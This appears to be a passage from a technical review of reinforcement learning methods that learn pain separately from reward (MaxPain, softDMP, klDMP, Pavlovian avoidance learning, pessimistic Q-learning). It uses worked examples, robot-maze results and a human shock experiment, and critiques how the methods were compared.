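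The drawback is that the pain network rarely trains on the moves the robot makes most. In the example, only 6% of the right turns reach it, yet it has to judge right turns too. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied a related mismatch in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. Their safety value function, trained on data from a cautious policy, misjudged the actions of the policy that performed the task. They trained it on data from both policies and made its underlying measure of failure smoother. A real robot arm then completed its task safely in 80% of attempts, compared with 38% for an earlier method that switched abruptly between the policies. The pain network in softDMP faces a similar gap, although its data lean towards danger rather than caution.

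### Robot results from 2024

Wang and Uchibe tested softDMP in the three simulated Turtlebot3 mazes, both with a shared buffer and with separate ones. Besides DQN and Deep MaxPain, the five-run comparison included soft Q-learning (SQL), which has one value function and a mellow-max backup. For SQL and softDMP, they tried η at 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 0, with the opposite sign for pain, and plotted the best setting for each maze:

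| Maze | SQL | softDMP, shared buffer | softDMP, separate buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-maze | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| T-maze | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Three rooms | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |

softDMP generally took fewer steps and had fewer collisions than both DQN and Deep MaxPain. Separate buffers usually improved its results further. In the three-room maze, however, they gave shorter paths but more collisions than a shared buffer, so the better choice there depends on how much collisions matter.

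Gentler backups probably don't explain all of the improvement, because both versions of softDMP did best in the U-maze at η = 1,000, where each backup is within 0.0016 of Deep MaxPain's. The finite η may still have helped by varying the robot's choices early in training, when the Q-values were close together.

Choosing the best of five settings also favours the softened methods, because DQN and Deep MaxPain had only one setting each. Even if all five settings were equally good, the best score would be expected to beat the average by about 1.2 times the standard error of a five-run mean. That error can be large. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark study of safe reinforcement learning, ran each method 20 times on eight tasks and found that with only five runs, the 95% confidence interval was about ±22% of the mean. This is only a rough guide, because the robots and algorithms were different, but it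 suggests that small gaps between methods in the mazes are weak evidence that one is better.

SQL produced the most surprising result. Its best setting in every maze was η = 0, the plain mean, and Wang and Uchibe call its collision avoidance in the T-maze and the three-room maze impressive. The mean backup gives the value of taking one chosen action and then moving at random. For the robot at the wall, the target for approaching the wall is 0.9 × (−0.167) = −0.15, compared with 0.45 for the max. The target is negative because a random move might hit the wall, even though a good turn is available. Unlike SARSA's caution, this caution doesn't fade as the robot explores less. Wang and Uchibe explain that the mean balances the reckless behavior the max produces against the overly cautious behavior the min produces.

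The three-room maze also exposed a weakness of the separate buffers. The number of steps to the goal dropped steeply at first, rose again midway through training, and then settled. Wang and Uchibe suggest that the separate buffer helps the pain network learn quickly at the start, but once the robot concentrates on reaching the goal, it collects less useful experience of pain, and the network may overfit to what remains in the buffer. They think the number of steps then settles because the hard-max weighting increasingly picks the reward-seeking policy.

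### Each policy as the other's prior

In softDMP, the two networks learn separately and meet only when the robot picks an action. If the best path to the goal runs along a wall, the reward network never takes the wall into account. klDMP changes this by replacing the uniform policy in the mellow-max. Each side now pays a charge for departing from the other side's policy, which serves as its prior. The targets become

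target⁺ = r⁺ + (γ⁺/η⁺) log Σ ¬π⁻(a′ | s′) exp(η⁺ Q⁺(s′, a′))

target⁻ = r⁻ + (γ⁻/η⁻) log Σ π⁺(a′ | s′) exp(η⁻ Q⁻(s′, a′))

where η⁻ is negative and ¬π⁻ is the pain-avoiding policy. If both priors were uniform, these would be softDMP's targets. The policies follow the same pattern:

π⁺(a | s) ∝ ¬π⁻(a | s) exp(η⁺ Q⁺(s, a))

¬π⁻(a | s) ∝ π⁺(a | s) exp(−η⁻ Q⁻(s, a))

Each network has two outputs, one for its Q-values and one for its policy. The policy output learns to match the formula above, and periodically updated copies of the networks supply the priors.

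The two-route problem shows how coupling changes the reward-seeking policy. At A, the short route has a reward value of 0.9 and a pain value of −0.9, and the long route has values of 0.81 and 0. Suppose the pain-avoiding policy is fixed at η⁻ = −10, so it prefers the long route by about 8,100 to 1. With η⁺ = 10, the coupled reward policy takes the short route only once in about 3,300 choices. With η⁺ = 100 it takes each route half the time, and with η⁺ = 1,000 it practically always takes the short one. The exponents add, so the coupled reward policy ranks actions by η⁺Q⁺ + |η⁻|Q⁻, which is the weighted sum of values used in the original MaxPain.

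The pain side changes more fundamentally. Because of the pit, the hard min gives B a pain value of −1 however the agent behaves. With klDMP at η⁻ = −10, the pain value depends on how often the reward-seeking policy would choose the pit:

| Probability of choosing the pit | Pain value of B |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | −0.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.31 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.02 |

klDMP therefore stops treating every possible mistake as equally relevant, which should reduce the over-caution of the min. But its pain value now resembles SARSA's in that the warning fades as the agent becomes more confident of avoiding the pit.

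Confidence can also grow too fast, because each policy multiplies the other's probabilities and the product becomes the next prior. Shared preferences therefore grow stronger with each update. At B, both policies favor the goal over the pit. With η at 10 for reward and −10 for pain, and exact Q-values for the two actions, the pain value of B is −0.93 while the priors are still uniform. It shrinks to −0.07 after one round of policy updates and to almost zero after the next.

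klDMP counters this by softening the priors before using them. A setting called ε controls the amount, and at ε = 0 there is no softening. The simplest way to soften a prior is to replace a share ε of it with equal probabilities. At B, with ε = 0.3, the pit would then always keep a probability of at least 0.15, and the pain value could not rise above about −0.81.

### klDMP in grid worlds

In their 2026 experiments, Wang and Uchibe started with the separately trained goal-seeking and pain-avoiding agents in the U-shaped maze and used each agent's fixed policy as the prior for the other. With a large η⁺, the goal-seeking agent followed almost the same shortcuts as before, and it became more cautious as η⁺ decreased. The pain-avoiding agent showed the mirror-image pattern. The formulas predict this behaviour, and the results were calculated exactly, so they are not due to chance.

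In the next experiment, both sides learned together. At η = 1,000 and without softening, the priors sharpened quickly, little pain spread through the maze, and the agent took risky shortcuts. With ε = 0.3, both kinds of value spread further and the agent moved more safely. Over five runs, ε between 0.3 and 0.6 gave, on average, fast learning with few collisions. Softening mattered most when η was small, which is when the priors have the most influence.

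They also compared three ways of handling experience in a 36 by 19 grid with three rooms. The agent learned from each step once and then discarded it, replayed experience from one shared buffer, or replayed it from two separate buffers. Both forms of replay made learning more stable. Separate buffers led to faster learning, shorter paths and fewer collisions, both for klDMP and a version without coupling. Under strong coupling, agents without separate buffers often fell back on shortcuts. The map of reward values hardly changed between the two replay methods, but the map of pain values showed the dangerous areas much more clearly with separate buffers.

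This result is more favourable to separate buffers than the robot's three-room test in 2024, where a shared buffer led to fewer collisions. The grid agents used tables, so training on one square could not distort the pain value of another. A neural network can overfit to a narrow set of experiences, and Wang and Uchibe suspected that this happened in the robot maze.

### klDMP on the simulated robot

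The 2026 robot experiments used the same three mazes, again with five runs per method. DQN had the longest paths and the most collisions, especially in the three-room maze. SQL with the mean operator collided much less but took longer paths than the two-network methods. softDMP quickly reduced its collisions early in training and found efficient routes, but its collision rate varied more in the three-room maze. klDMP learned slightly more slowly at first, but then had steadier collision rates than softDMP, and its path lengths were competitive.

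Wang and Uchibe suggest that the coupled updates stabilise learning as the priors become more informative. The slow start fits this account, because an untrained policy is a poor prior for the other side. The main benefit they claim is better coordination between the two sides.

Steadiness is hard to establish with five runs. If each method's results follow a bell curve, one method's spread between runs has to be about three times the other's for a standard test to find the difference significant at the 5% level. Five runs can also miss rare failures, which makes a method look steadier than it is. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a small navigation task on which about one DQN run in twenty goes badly wrong. Ten runs miss these failures about 60% of the time, and five would miss them 77% of the time.

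### Problems with the comparison

The settings also favoured klDMP, because Wang and Uchibe tuned it by scanning η and ε in the new experiments, choosing η = 1,000 and ε = 0.6, while softDMP and SQL kept settings from the earlier work. For softDMP they used η = 10,000, which the 2026 paper describes as the best value from 2024. For softDMP with separate buffers, however, the 2024 paper lists 1,000 for the U-maze and the three-room maze and 100 for the T-maze. It includes 10,000 among the values tried but does not name it as the best for any maze.

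The discrepancy probably matters most in the T-maze. The backup is almost a hard max or min at both η = 1,000 and η = 10,000, so the change has little direct effect on the values in the other two mazes. At η = 100 the policies are noticeably more random. When the goal is 20 moves away and the reward discount factor is 0.99, wasting one move lowers the reward value by about 0.04. A reward-seeking policy at η = 100 picks the wasteful move about once for every 60 times it picks the better one, while at η = 10,000 it never does. The robot's experience was therefore less varied than it would have been under the setting that had worked best.

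klDMP's own settings raise a further doubt about the role of coupling, since a large η weakens the priors. If softening works by mixing in equal probabilities, then at ε = 0.6 every one of the five actions keeps a prior probability of at least 0.12. With η = 1,000, klDMP's backups would then lie within about 0.002 of the hard max and min, as softDMP's do. The pain side's strongest preference could outweigh a difference of only 0.0015 in reward value, whereas a wasted move next to the goal costs 0.05. On these assumptions, coupling would act as little more than a tie-breaker once the robot had learned its values, although it could matter more early on.

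klDMP has separate policy outputs that learn gradually from slowly changing targets, while softDMP computes its policies directly from its latest Q-values. This difference could by itself make the robot's behaviour less erratic, which might explain klDMP's steadier collision rates. Testing a version of klDMP with the same policy outputs but uniform priors would show how much the coupling adds.

In the three-room maze, where klDMP's advantage in steadiness was clearest, it was also not compared with the softDMP version that had the fewest collisions there in 2024. That version used a shared buffer and η = 10. In 2026, all the two-network methods used separate buffers, because these had worked better in the grid worlds.

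## How much weight to give pain: simulations and an experiment with people

Any agent that keeps pain separate from reward needs a rule for how much weight to give pain. An engineer can fix the weight in advance or let the predicted values set it, as in Deep MaxPain's hard-max rule. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) set it from the agent's recent prediction errors. Their agent is cautious while its predictions are poor and bolder once they improve. They tried this in grid worlds, then tested whether people behave similarly when they risk electric shocks. Seymour, who co-wrote the 2017 MaxPain paper, is also an author of this study.

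### A fear value for places

The model is called Pavlovian avoidance learning (PAL), after a distinction in psychology. Instrumental learning discovers which actions bring good results. Pavlovian learning discovers which situations come before harm, and it triggers a ready-made reaction such as pulling the hand back. In PAL, the instrumental part is ordinary Q-learning on the total reward R, including punishments. The Pavlovian part receives only the punishment,

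p = −min(R, 0)

and learns a fear value for each state:

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α [p + γ V_p(s′) − V_p(s)]

Pain is a positive number here, so a high fear value marks a dangerous place. The agent adds fear only to the scores of withdrawal actions:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω V_p(s), if a is a withdrawal action

ρ(s, a) = (1 − ω) Q(s, a), otherwise

The agent then chooses by softmax. The weight ω is the share given to fear, so it corresponds to 1 − w in MaxPain. Suppose that going forward has a Q-value of 0.5, withdrawing has a Q-value of 0.3, and the fear value of the place is 0.4. At ω = 0.2, going forward scores 0.4 and withdrawing scores 0.32, so the agent prefers to go forward. At ω = 0.5, going forward scores 0.25 and withdrawing scores 0.35, so it prefers to withdraw. The preference switches at ω = 1/3.

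In the adjustable version, two more formulas set the weight:

Ω ← (1 − α_Ω α) Ω + α_Ω α |δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

Here δ is the prediction error of the Q-learner, and Ω is a running average of its size, which psychologists call associability. The parameter α_Ω determines how quickly the average changes, and κ converts it into a weight between 0 and 1.

PAL differs from MaxPain in ways that limit what it can show about MaxPain. It has no separate reward value, and it counts punishment twice, once in Q and once in V_p. It assigns fear values to places, not actions, so they cannot rank two actions by how painful they are. Most importantly, the fear update has no min. It uses the next state the agent actually reaches, so V_p predicts the pain the agent will meet if it keeps behaving as it does now. In the two-route problem, MaxPain gives B a pain value of −1 however the agent behaves, while PAL gives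 B a fear value of 0.1 if the agent slips into the pit on one visit in ten, and that value fades to zero if the agent stops slipping. These experiments therefore test whether it helps to learn punishment separately, but they do not test the max-min rule.

A large reward cannot cancel the fear value, because rewards never enter V_p. In that sense it is the "un-erasable" memory that Mahajan and colleagues call it, but safe experience gradually erases it. With a step size of 0.1, ten painless visits to B reduce its fear value to 35% of what it was.

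### Fixed and adjustable fear in a grid world

In the main simulation, the agent crossed a grid from the top right corner to a goal worth +1 in the bottom left. Some squares along the way cost 0.1 each. One move in ten went astray and took the agent sideways. The team ran each version of the agent ten times for 1,000 episodes, and added up the pain it suffered and the steps it took:

| Fear weight ω | Total pain | Total steps |
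|---|---|---|
| 0.5, fixed | Lowest of the three fixed weights | More than with weaker fear |
| 0.9, fixed | High | High |
| Adjustable | Almost as low as at 0.5 | Far fewer than at 0.5 or 0.9 |

Raising the weight on pain, up to 0.5, reduced the pain the agent received but made its journeys longer. At 0.9, the agent lost track of the goal, and because an episode ended only when it got there, it kept wandering and receiving pain.

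Part of this failure probably comes from the factor 1 − ω, which shrinks the Q-values and, like MaxPain's weights, makes choices more random. The softmax parameter η rose from 1 to 26 during training. Close to the goal, a move towards it is worth about 0.02 more than a move away. With η at 26 and the fear value left out, a plain Q-learner would choose the better move 1.7 times as often as the worse one. The ratio falls to 1.3 at ω = 0.5 and 1.05 at ω = 0.9, so an agent with a weight of 0.9 would have trouble finding its goal even where nothing causes pain.

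The adjustable weight fell as the agent learned and settled at about 0.42. It did not fall further because the agent's moves kept going astray, so it kept making errors. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that associability cannot distinguish uncertainty that the agent could reduce by learning from uncertainty caused by a noisy environment.

The fear weight also rises after any surprise, good or bad. With these settings (α = 0.1, α_Ω = 0.6 and κ = 6.5), it starts at zero, and the first painful square raises it by about 0.04, while the first arrival at the goal raises it by 0.39. Finding the reward therefore increases the agent's caution about ten times as much as getting hurt does. The weight can also be too low when a danger is severe but perfectly predictable, because it shrinks as the prediction errors shrink to zero. Only the Q-values then protect the agent.

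The comparison also gave the adjustable agent an advantage. The team tuned α_Ω and κ separately for each environment, using a score that rises as pain and steps fall, but tried only three fixed weights in this grid. A fixed weight of 0.3 might have done nearly as well. They claim only that suitable settings exist, and they found that nearby settings gave similar results.

The agent learned its withdrawal actions before the 1,000 episodes, by training in the same grid with punishments only. One peer reviewer of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* objected that an agent would have to meet a lot of danger to prepare this way. The authors replied that evolution could have prepared animals. Robots did not evolve, so engineers would have to program the reactions or include the pre-training collisions in the robot's total. The authors also tried an agent that learned its withdrawal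 actions during the episodes, using separate Q-values for punishment, and its pain and step counts were similar. That version is closer to MaxPain, since it learns how painful individual actions are.

### Moving goals, predators and walls

An adjustable weight should be most useful when the environment changes. Mahajan and colleagues moved the goal from the bottom left corner to the bottom right after 500 episodes. The adjustable agent found the new goal efficiently. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 kept repeating its old behavior, and its high values spread less far from the new goal. The move must at first have made the adjustable agent more fearful, because a missing reward produces a large prediction error. Its fear could then subside as it learned that the goal was no longer in the old corner.

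The team tested PAL in three more environments. One had three routes to the goal with different amounts of pain. Another had a moving predator, and meeting it brought a penalty of 1 and ended the episode. The last was the wall maze from the 2017 MaxPain paper, where each collision brought a penalty of 0.1. The best fixed weight differed between environments, but the team found settings in each that let the adjustable agent balance pain against steps. The wall maze was well suited to a direct comparison of PAL with MaxPain, but the team compared only versions of PAL there.

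### How avoidance hides a reward

In a T-shaped maze, an agent with a constant fear weight favoured a small reward over a large one that was slightly better after discounting, even with the pain of reaching it. The left arm led to a reward of 0.1. The right arm led to a reward of 1, behind a patch of painful squares that carried a total penalty of at least 0.5. The plain Q-learner went to each goal about equally often. The stronger the fear, the less the value of the large reward spread back towards the junction.

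This happens because Q-learning is slow to credit early steps for a later reward. Suppose the agent has to take five painful steps and then one more to reach the goal. On its first crossing, it records all five penalties but credits only the last step with the reward. That credit can move back only one step per crossing, so it reaches the step into the patch on the sixth crossing at the earliest. Until then, the agent's estimate of that step's value reflects only the penalties.

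A plain Q-learner makes enough crossings early in training, when it acts largely at random. A fearful agent turns back more often, so it needs more trips to make the same six crossings, but its choices become less random with every episode. If it stops exploring before the credit has reached the junction, it settles for the small reward, and nothing it experiences afterwards contradicts that choice. Q-learning can learn from imperfect behaviour, but that does not help here because the agent has no experience of the far side.

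MaxPain has the same weakness. Its reward table ignores the five penalties, so they would not lower the patch's values there, but the goal's value still has to spread back through the patch one step at a time. Unlike the pit that had closed, the danger in the T-maze is real, but the agent never learns whether it is worth crossing.

An adjustable weight can partly solve this problem. An agent that stays on familiar, painless ground makes few errors, so its fear weight falls and it may try the patch again. However, the Q-value of the first painful step still contains the old penalties, so the agent also needs some randomness in its choices to take that step. The team used only fixed weights in the T-maze, so how often an agent with an adjustable weight would have stopped avoiding the patch is unknown.

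Whether the avoidance is a mistake depends on what the pain represents. An agent that turns left in this maze loses little reward, because the two arms are nearly equal. Mahajan and colleagues point out that later gains cannot make up for some damage, and an animal or robot facing such damage might be right to give up the larger reward. But this agent turns left because it has too little information about the right arm, not because it has weighed the damage against the reward.

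In a separate simulation with three routes that differed in how painful they were, giving pain more weight made the agent safer up to a weight of 0.7. Above that, the agent incurred more pain and took more steps. At the highest weight, it spent much of its time on the longest route, which had no painful squares, but the goal's value had only a weak influence there. The agent wandered for so long that stray moves still put it on painful squares.

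### Jellyfish and electric shocks

To find out whether people adjust their fear in this way, Mahajan and colleagues had 28 healthy volunteers wear virtual-reality headsets. In each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and took on one of four colours. The volunteer then had about two seconds to touch it or pull their hand back. Some responses led to a painful shock to the hand, which the team set at 80% of the most each person was willing to tolerate for the whole experiment.

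Each colour had its own rule, which the volunteers had to discover. For two of the jellyfish, nothing they did made any difference in the first half:

| Jellyfish | Correct response, trials 1–120 | Correct response, trials 121–240 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Touch | Touch |
| 2 | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| 3 | None | Touch |
| 4 | None | Withdraw |

The chance of a shock was 20% after a correct response, 80% after a wrong one, and 50% where there was no correct response. If fear biases people towards withdrawal, they should pull back too often from jellyfish they ought to touch, and withdraw faster than they approach. If the bias depends on uncertainty, it should weaken in the second half.

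The volunteers received 89 shocks on average. Someone responding at random would expect 120, and someone who knew all the rules from the start would still expect 66. The volunteers therefore achieved a little over half of the possible reduction in shocks.

Direct measures of the bias gave no significant result. The evidence that volunteers withdrew too often in the first half fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.0504), and the evidence for faster withdrawals was weaker (p = 0.088). The key prediction, that the bias would shrink once the jellyfish became controllable, was not supported by a significant result for either choices (p = 0.76) or reaction times (p = 0.15). Mahajan and colleagues argue that these measures are noisy because they do not distinguish a fearful withdrawal from one tried at random, and because they ignore the volunteers' general tendency to touch the jellyfish,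 which was clear in the data (p = 0.0004).

### What the model comparison supports

The positive result comes from fitting four models to the volunteers' behaviour. The simplest only learned the value of touching and withdrawing. The others added, in turn, a constant preference for one response, a fixed fear weight, and an adjustable fear weight in place of the fixed one. The team scored them by a measure called LOOIC, which estimates how badly a model predicts data left out of the fit, so lower is better. The last column converts the scores for choices into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the response a volunteer actually made:

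| Model | LOOIC, choices | LOOIC, choices and reaction times | Average probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 | 54.3% |
| + constant preference | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 | 55.3% |
| + fixed fear | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 | 55.4% |
| + adjustable fear | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 | 55.7% |

The adjustable model scores best on both measures. A fixed fear weight hardly improves the fit, and letting the weight vary helps much more. But the largest gain comes from the constant preference, which is unrelated to fear. The improvement from adjustable fear is also small, at 0.3 percentage points per choice. Random guessing would score 50%, so most of the volunteers' behavior remains unexplained, although many of their choices must have been guesses while two of the jellyfish were uncontrollable.

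Uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so a bias that depends on uncertainty would look much like one that fades with time. Volunteers may have grown used to the shocks or settled into a routine. None of the four models included the obvious alternative, a fear weight that declines with the number of trials. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less predictable halfway through. They also note that their model leaves out the body's own ways of dulling pain under stress, which could work in the opposite direction.

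The reaction times support the theory less than the scores do. Volunteers withdrew slightly faster than they approached, as a fear bias would predict. To model the reaction times, the team assumed that a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, and does so faster when the two responses differ more in score. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, Mahajan (2025) notes that the fitted model reproduces the general shape of the reaction times but not the difference between withdrawals and approaches. He suggests that a model in which people can start out closer to one response might reproduce that difference. The team also recorded brain activity, muscle activity and skin conductance, which might have shown fear more directly, but movement corrupted the signals too badly for a reliable analysis.

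The experiment has little bearing on the central idea of MaxPain. Every trial ended after one response, so there were no next actions over which to take a max or a min. The only reward was avoiding the shock, so the volunteers never had to weigh gain against pain. A peer reviewer called the task artificial, objecting that nobody would touch a stinging jellyfish 88 times or be stung for pulling away from one.

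In a smaller experiment that did involve a goal, Mahajan and colleagues had 16 people walk 20 times through a virtual maze with three routes. Unmarked stretches of the maze gave shocks with a probability of 75%. The team plotted each person's shocks against their steps to look for a trade-off between safety and speed. But the layout creates this trade-off if the painless route is the longest, and the team accepts that the result reflects the constraints of the maze.

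### Anxiety and chronic pain

Psychologists often describe anxiety and chronic pain as the result of too much fear. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that these conditions may instead come from failing to reduce fear once the surroundings have become predictable. A person whose back has healed, for example, may keep avoiding movement and so never find out that moving no longer hurts. The T-maze poses the same problem, with the larger reward in place of a pain-free life.

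A grid simulation illustrated the idea. The agent could also choose to stay still, although doing so brought repeated pain. With a constant fear weight, it often stayed stuck in a painful place and failed to reach the goal within the 100-step limit. The agent with an adjustable weight reached the goal. A MaxPain agent that freezes, by contrast, stops in a painless place.

The two explanations lead to different treatments. If fear is too strong, therapy should weaken it, but if people cannot adjust it, therapy should help them tell which threats they can control, as some forms of cognitive behavioural therapy already do. Researchers could test this by comparing patients with healthy people, but for now it remains a suggestion because the jellyfish experiment included no patients. The team excluded one volunteer who turned out to have fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition.

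MaxPain's min has a closer counterpart in another account of anxiety. Mahajan describes work by Zorowitz and colleagues (2020), who modelled anxious people as expecting that they will later fail to avoid harm. This expectation spreads fear to situations far from any actual threat, much as the min spreads the pain of a wall across a maze.

### Threat instead of surprise

Later simulations in Mahajan's thesis address two weaknesses of the designs described so far. One is that surprise is a poor guide to danger. Mahajan built an agent with two sets of values for the same grid, which contained an unfamiliar object. The first set started out neutral, and the second started with a negative value for the object. The agent received signs of threat 90% of the time near the object and 10% of the time elsewhere, and used them to update its belief that it was under threat. The stronger this belief, the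 more weight the agent gave the second set.

This agent repeatedly approached the object and retreated, as mice do with unfamiliar objects. It did so an average of 336 times in 100,000 steps, compared with 12 times for an agent that had only the fearful values. Going back often gives an agent more chances to discover that something is harmless. But the grid contained no rewards or punishments, so the simulation cannot show whether the agent would have been safer.

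The other weakness is that values an agent has learned separately can add up to the wrong total. Mahajan gives an example with two kinds of juice that count equally, where going left is worth 3.5 and going right 4.5. Two Q-learners, one for each juice, give a total of 5 for both directions, so the agent has no preference. The totals are too high because each learner's values are calculated as if the agent will later make the best choice for that learner's juice, and the agent cannot make both choices. MaxPain's sum errs on the low side instead.

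Mahajan's solution is to train both learners by soft Q-learning. If the agent also combines the two sets of values with a matching soft formula, it is guaranteed to make the correct choice, but it then maximises a soft combination of the two rewards instead of their weighted sum. This guarantee does not extend to softDMP, because its pain side leans towards the worst action.

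## Could one value function do the same?

The caution of a robot with one value function usually depends on the size of its penalties. Mahajan and colleagues write that a single instrumental system with a higher sensitivity to punishment might behave much like their two-part agent, so they do not argue that the fear system is necessary. Other methods make a single learner pessimistic, limit how often it may come to harm, or judge it by its worst outcomes. The two-route problem shows which of these methods can replace MaxPain's pain table.

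### Raising the penalty

In the original two-route problem, a bigger penalty never changes Q-learning's route. Even with a pit worth −1,000, the agent can always pick the goal at B, so the short route is still worth 0.9 and the other 0.81.

The penalty starts to matter if the floor at B is slippery. Suppose an agent that heads for the goal falls into the pit with probability q, however well it chooses. Q-learning averages over this kind of chance, so with a pit worth −c the short route is worth

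0.9 × [(1 − q) − qc]

and the agent takes the long route when c is greater than 0.1/q − 1:

| Chance of slipping at B | Q-learning goes long when the penalty exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | No penalty is large enough |
| 0.1% | 99 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 5% | 1 |

SARSA had the same break-even points, but its slips came from exploration. Here the floor causes the slips, so the agent stays cautious even after it stops exploring.

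An engineer who doesn't know the slip rate has to guess the penalty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a formula for it:

penalty = (R_min − R_max) × D / C

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, and D is the agent's longest expected time to finish. C, which measures control, is the smallest difference that switching policies can make to the chance of ending safely. The formula applies to tasks without discounting, so this example uses a version of the two-route problem in which discounting is replaced by a reward of −0.1 for each ordinary step. With a slip rate of 1%, the agent again takes the long route once the penalty exceeds 9. The formula gives −1.1 × 3 / 0.01 = −330. The paper presents this value as the exact boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, but here it is about 37 times the penalty the agent needs.

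In a grid world with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. Their agent therefore estimates the penalty as it learns, from the lowest and highest values it has seen. A relatively small penalty was enough when the agent never slipped. When it slipped more often, it learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes.

They also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards. Over ten runs, a single-value learner with the estimated penalty failed far less often than the same learner without it. This is good evidence that one value function can produce careful navigation. However, the method covers only accidents that end the episode, and in the Turtlebot3 mazes the robot keeps moving after a collision.

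*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a similar bound for discounted tasks. Both results guarantee that the agent will not choose harm it can avoid, but neither requires it to keep its distance from harm. If the agent cannot slip, moving to B counts as safe because the goal can still be reached from there. MaxPain gives B a low pain value because the pit can be reached from there too.

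### Punishing a robot arm

Penalties can also get in the way of learning. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, trained a simulated arm of the humanoid robot NAO to reach for targets with its shoulder and elbow. The arm had a nociceptive signal (one that indicates actual or potential damage), which grew as a joint neared the end of its range. One group of learners received only a reward for reaching the target. A second also received the nociceptive signal as a punishment, which the program added to the reward. A third received the signal as an extra sensor input, without the punishment, and a fourth received it in both forms.

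Adding punishment to the reward made learning about 44% slower than with reward alone. It also raised total nociception during training by almost 50%, so the signal meant to protect the joints led to more strain on them. Adding the sensor input caused neither problem. After training, learners with the sensor input had 36% less nociception than those with punishment added to the reward, and 22% less than those with reward alone, though the second difference could easily be chance (p = 0.49).

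Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that the cause is adding reward and punishment into one number. A reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 gives the same total as a reward of 10 with no punishment. MaxPain in its current form would not solve this problem, because it also starts from the total for each step.

The learning rule may also have contributed. Their learner adjusts its policy only after outcomes that are better than expected, so punishment never moves the policy directly away from an action. They also chose the settings for each group by accuracy alone, and ended up with a maximum punishment of 0.1, compared with a reward of 10. In *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, they tried four shapes of punishment function with the same learner and arm, and punishment still slowed learning.

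Other robot studies had different results. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues describe an earlier reaching task in which Tamosiunaite and colleagues punished the arm at its joint limits, and it learned faster. They also describe a learner by Balkenius and Winberg that solved a maze in fewer steps with a separate punishment module, which suppressed actions that had led to harm. The maze result supports separating the signals, although the learner did not use a worst-case backup.

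The arm experiment also suggests letting the robot sense danger, a remedy that needs no second value function. The Turtlebot3's lidar already provided this sensing for every method tested in the simulated mazes.

### Pessimism in one table

A single table can include the worst case directly. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, imagine an adversary who may seize control in the next state, with probability k, and pick the worst action. The target becomes

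r + γ[(1 − k) max Q(s′, a′) + k min Q(s′, a′)]

At k = 0 this is Q-learning. Gaskett had earlier proposed a similar method, β-pessimistic Q-learning, which other researchers have used to model anxious behaviour.

In the two-route problem with a pit worth −1, B is worth (1 − k) − k, or 1 − 2k. The short route is worth 0.9(1 − 2k), which is less than the long route's 0.81 when k is above 0.05. One table is therefore enough to make the agent take the long route, even if it never slips. The same formula applies to a SARSA agent that slips with probability k, but here the engineer sets k, and it does not shrink as exploration fades.

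Klima and colleagues prove that the values converge for any fixed k. They tested the method on the cliff and on a grid with puddles, where a step into danger carried a penalty of 100. In one test they trained each learner without attacks, then let an adversary take over on 0.1% to 20% of steps. In the puddle grid, the pessimistic learner got more reward than Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA at every rate. Even at 0.1% it chose a path as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. On the cliff, which offers few paths, it did about as well as the best of the others. It also beat the others in most cases when k did not match the true rate of attack.

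Those are small simulated worlds, but the Turtlebot3 results suggest the same conclusion. Soft Q-learning with a plain mean, which uses one value function, avoided collisions well.

The pessimistic table also works better than MaxPain when the detour is missing. For a pit worth −c, the agent takes the detour if k is above 0.1/(1 + c), and without a detour it still goes to B if k is below 1/(1 + c). Setting k = 0.09 satisfies both conditions for every pit from about −0.12 to −10. A single MaxPain weight produces both behaviors only over a tenfold range of penalties, and the agent freezes at A when the pit is worse than that. The single table works over a wider range because a fall also prevents the agent from reaching its goal, and its values include that loss even when the pit is mild.

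### What the second table adds

A separate pain table preserves pain that a later reward would cancel. Suppose a coin worth +1 lies at the bottom of the pit, and the agent picks it up one step after falling. In a single table, the fall is worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. The pessimistic agent then takes the long route only if k is above 0.091, almost double the earlier threshold. MaxPain's pain value for the fall is still −1, and its scores for the two routes do not change.

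Mahajan and colleagues defend their fear system with a similar point, that greater rewards cannot erase its memory of punishment. But that memory does not always determine the choice. If the goal on both routes is worth 10 instead of 1, MaxPain with equal weights scores both routes at 4.05, and if the goal is worth any more, it takes the short route. The single pessimistic table with k above 0.1 takes the long route however much the goal is worth, because it also accounts for the chance of losing the goal.

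The two methods differ more over hazards that take several mistakes to reach. Suppose the wrong action at B leads only to a ledge, where the agent can still step to the goal or fall into the pit. MaxPain's behavior hardly changes: it takes the short route at weights above 0.90 instead of 0.91. The pessimistic table now needs k above 0.21 instead of 0.05 to avoid the short route, because two mistakes in a row have a probability of k². The table's lower caution is justified if mistakes are independent. If one fault, such as a jammed wheel, can cause several mistakes, k² is too low and MaxPain's wider margin makes more sense.

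The other advantage is that an engineer can reweight pain without retraining. With a single table, changing k or the penalty means recomputing the values, though the agent may not have to crash again. The method of Klima and colleagues is off-policy, so the agent could relearn from stored experience if it has kept enough.

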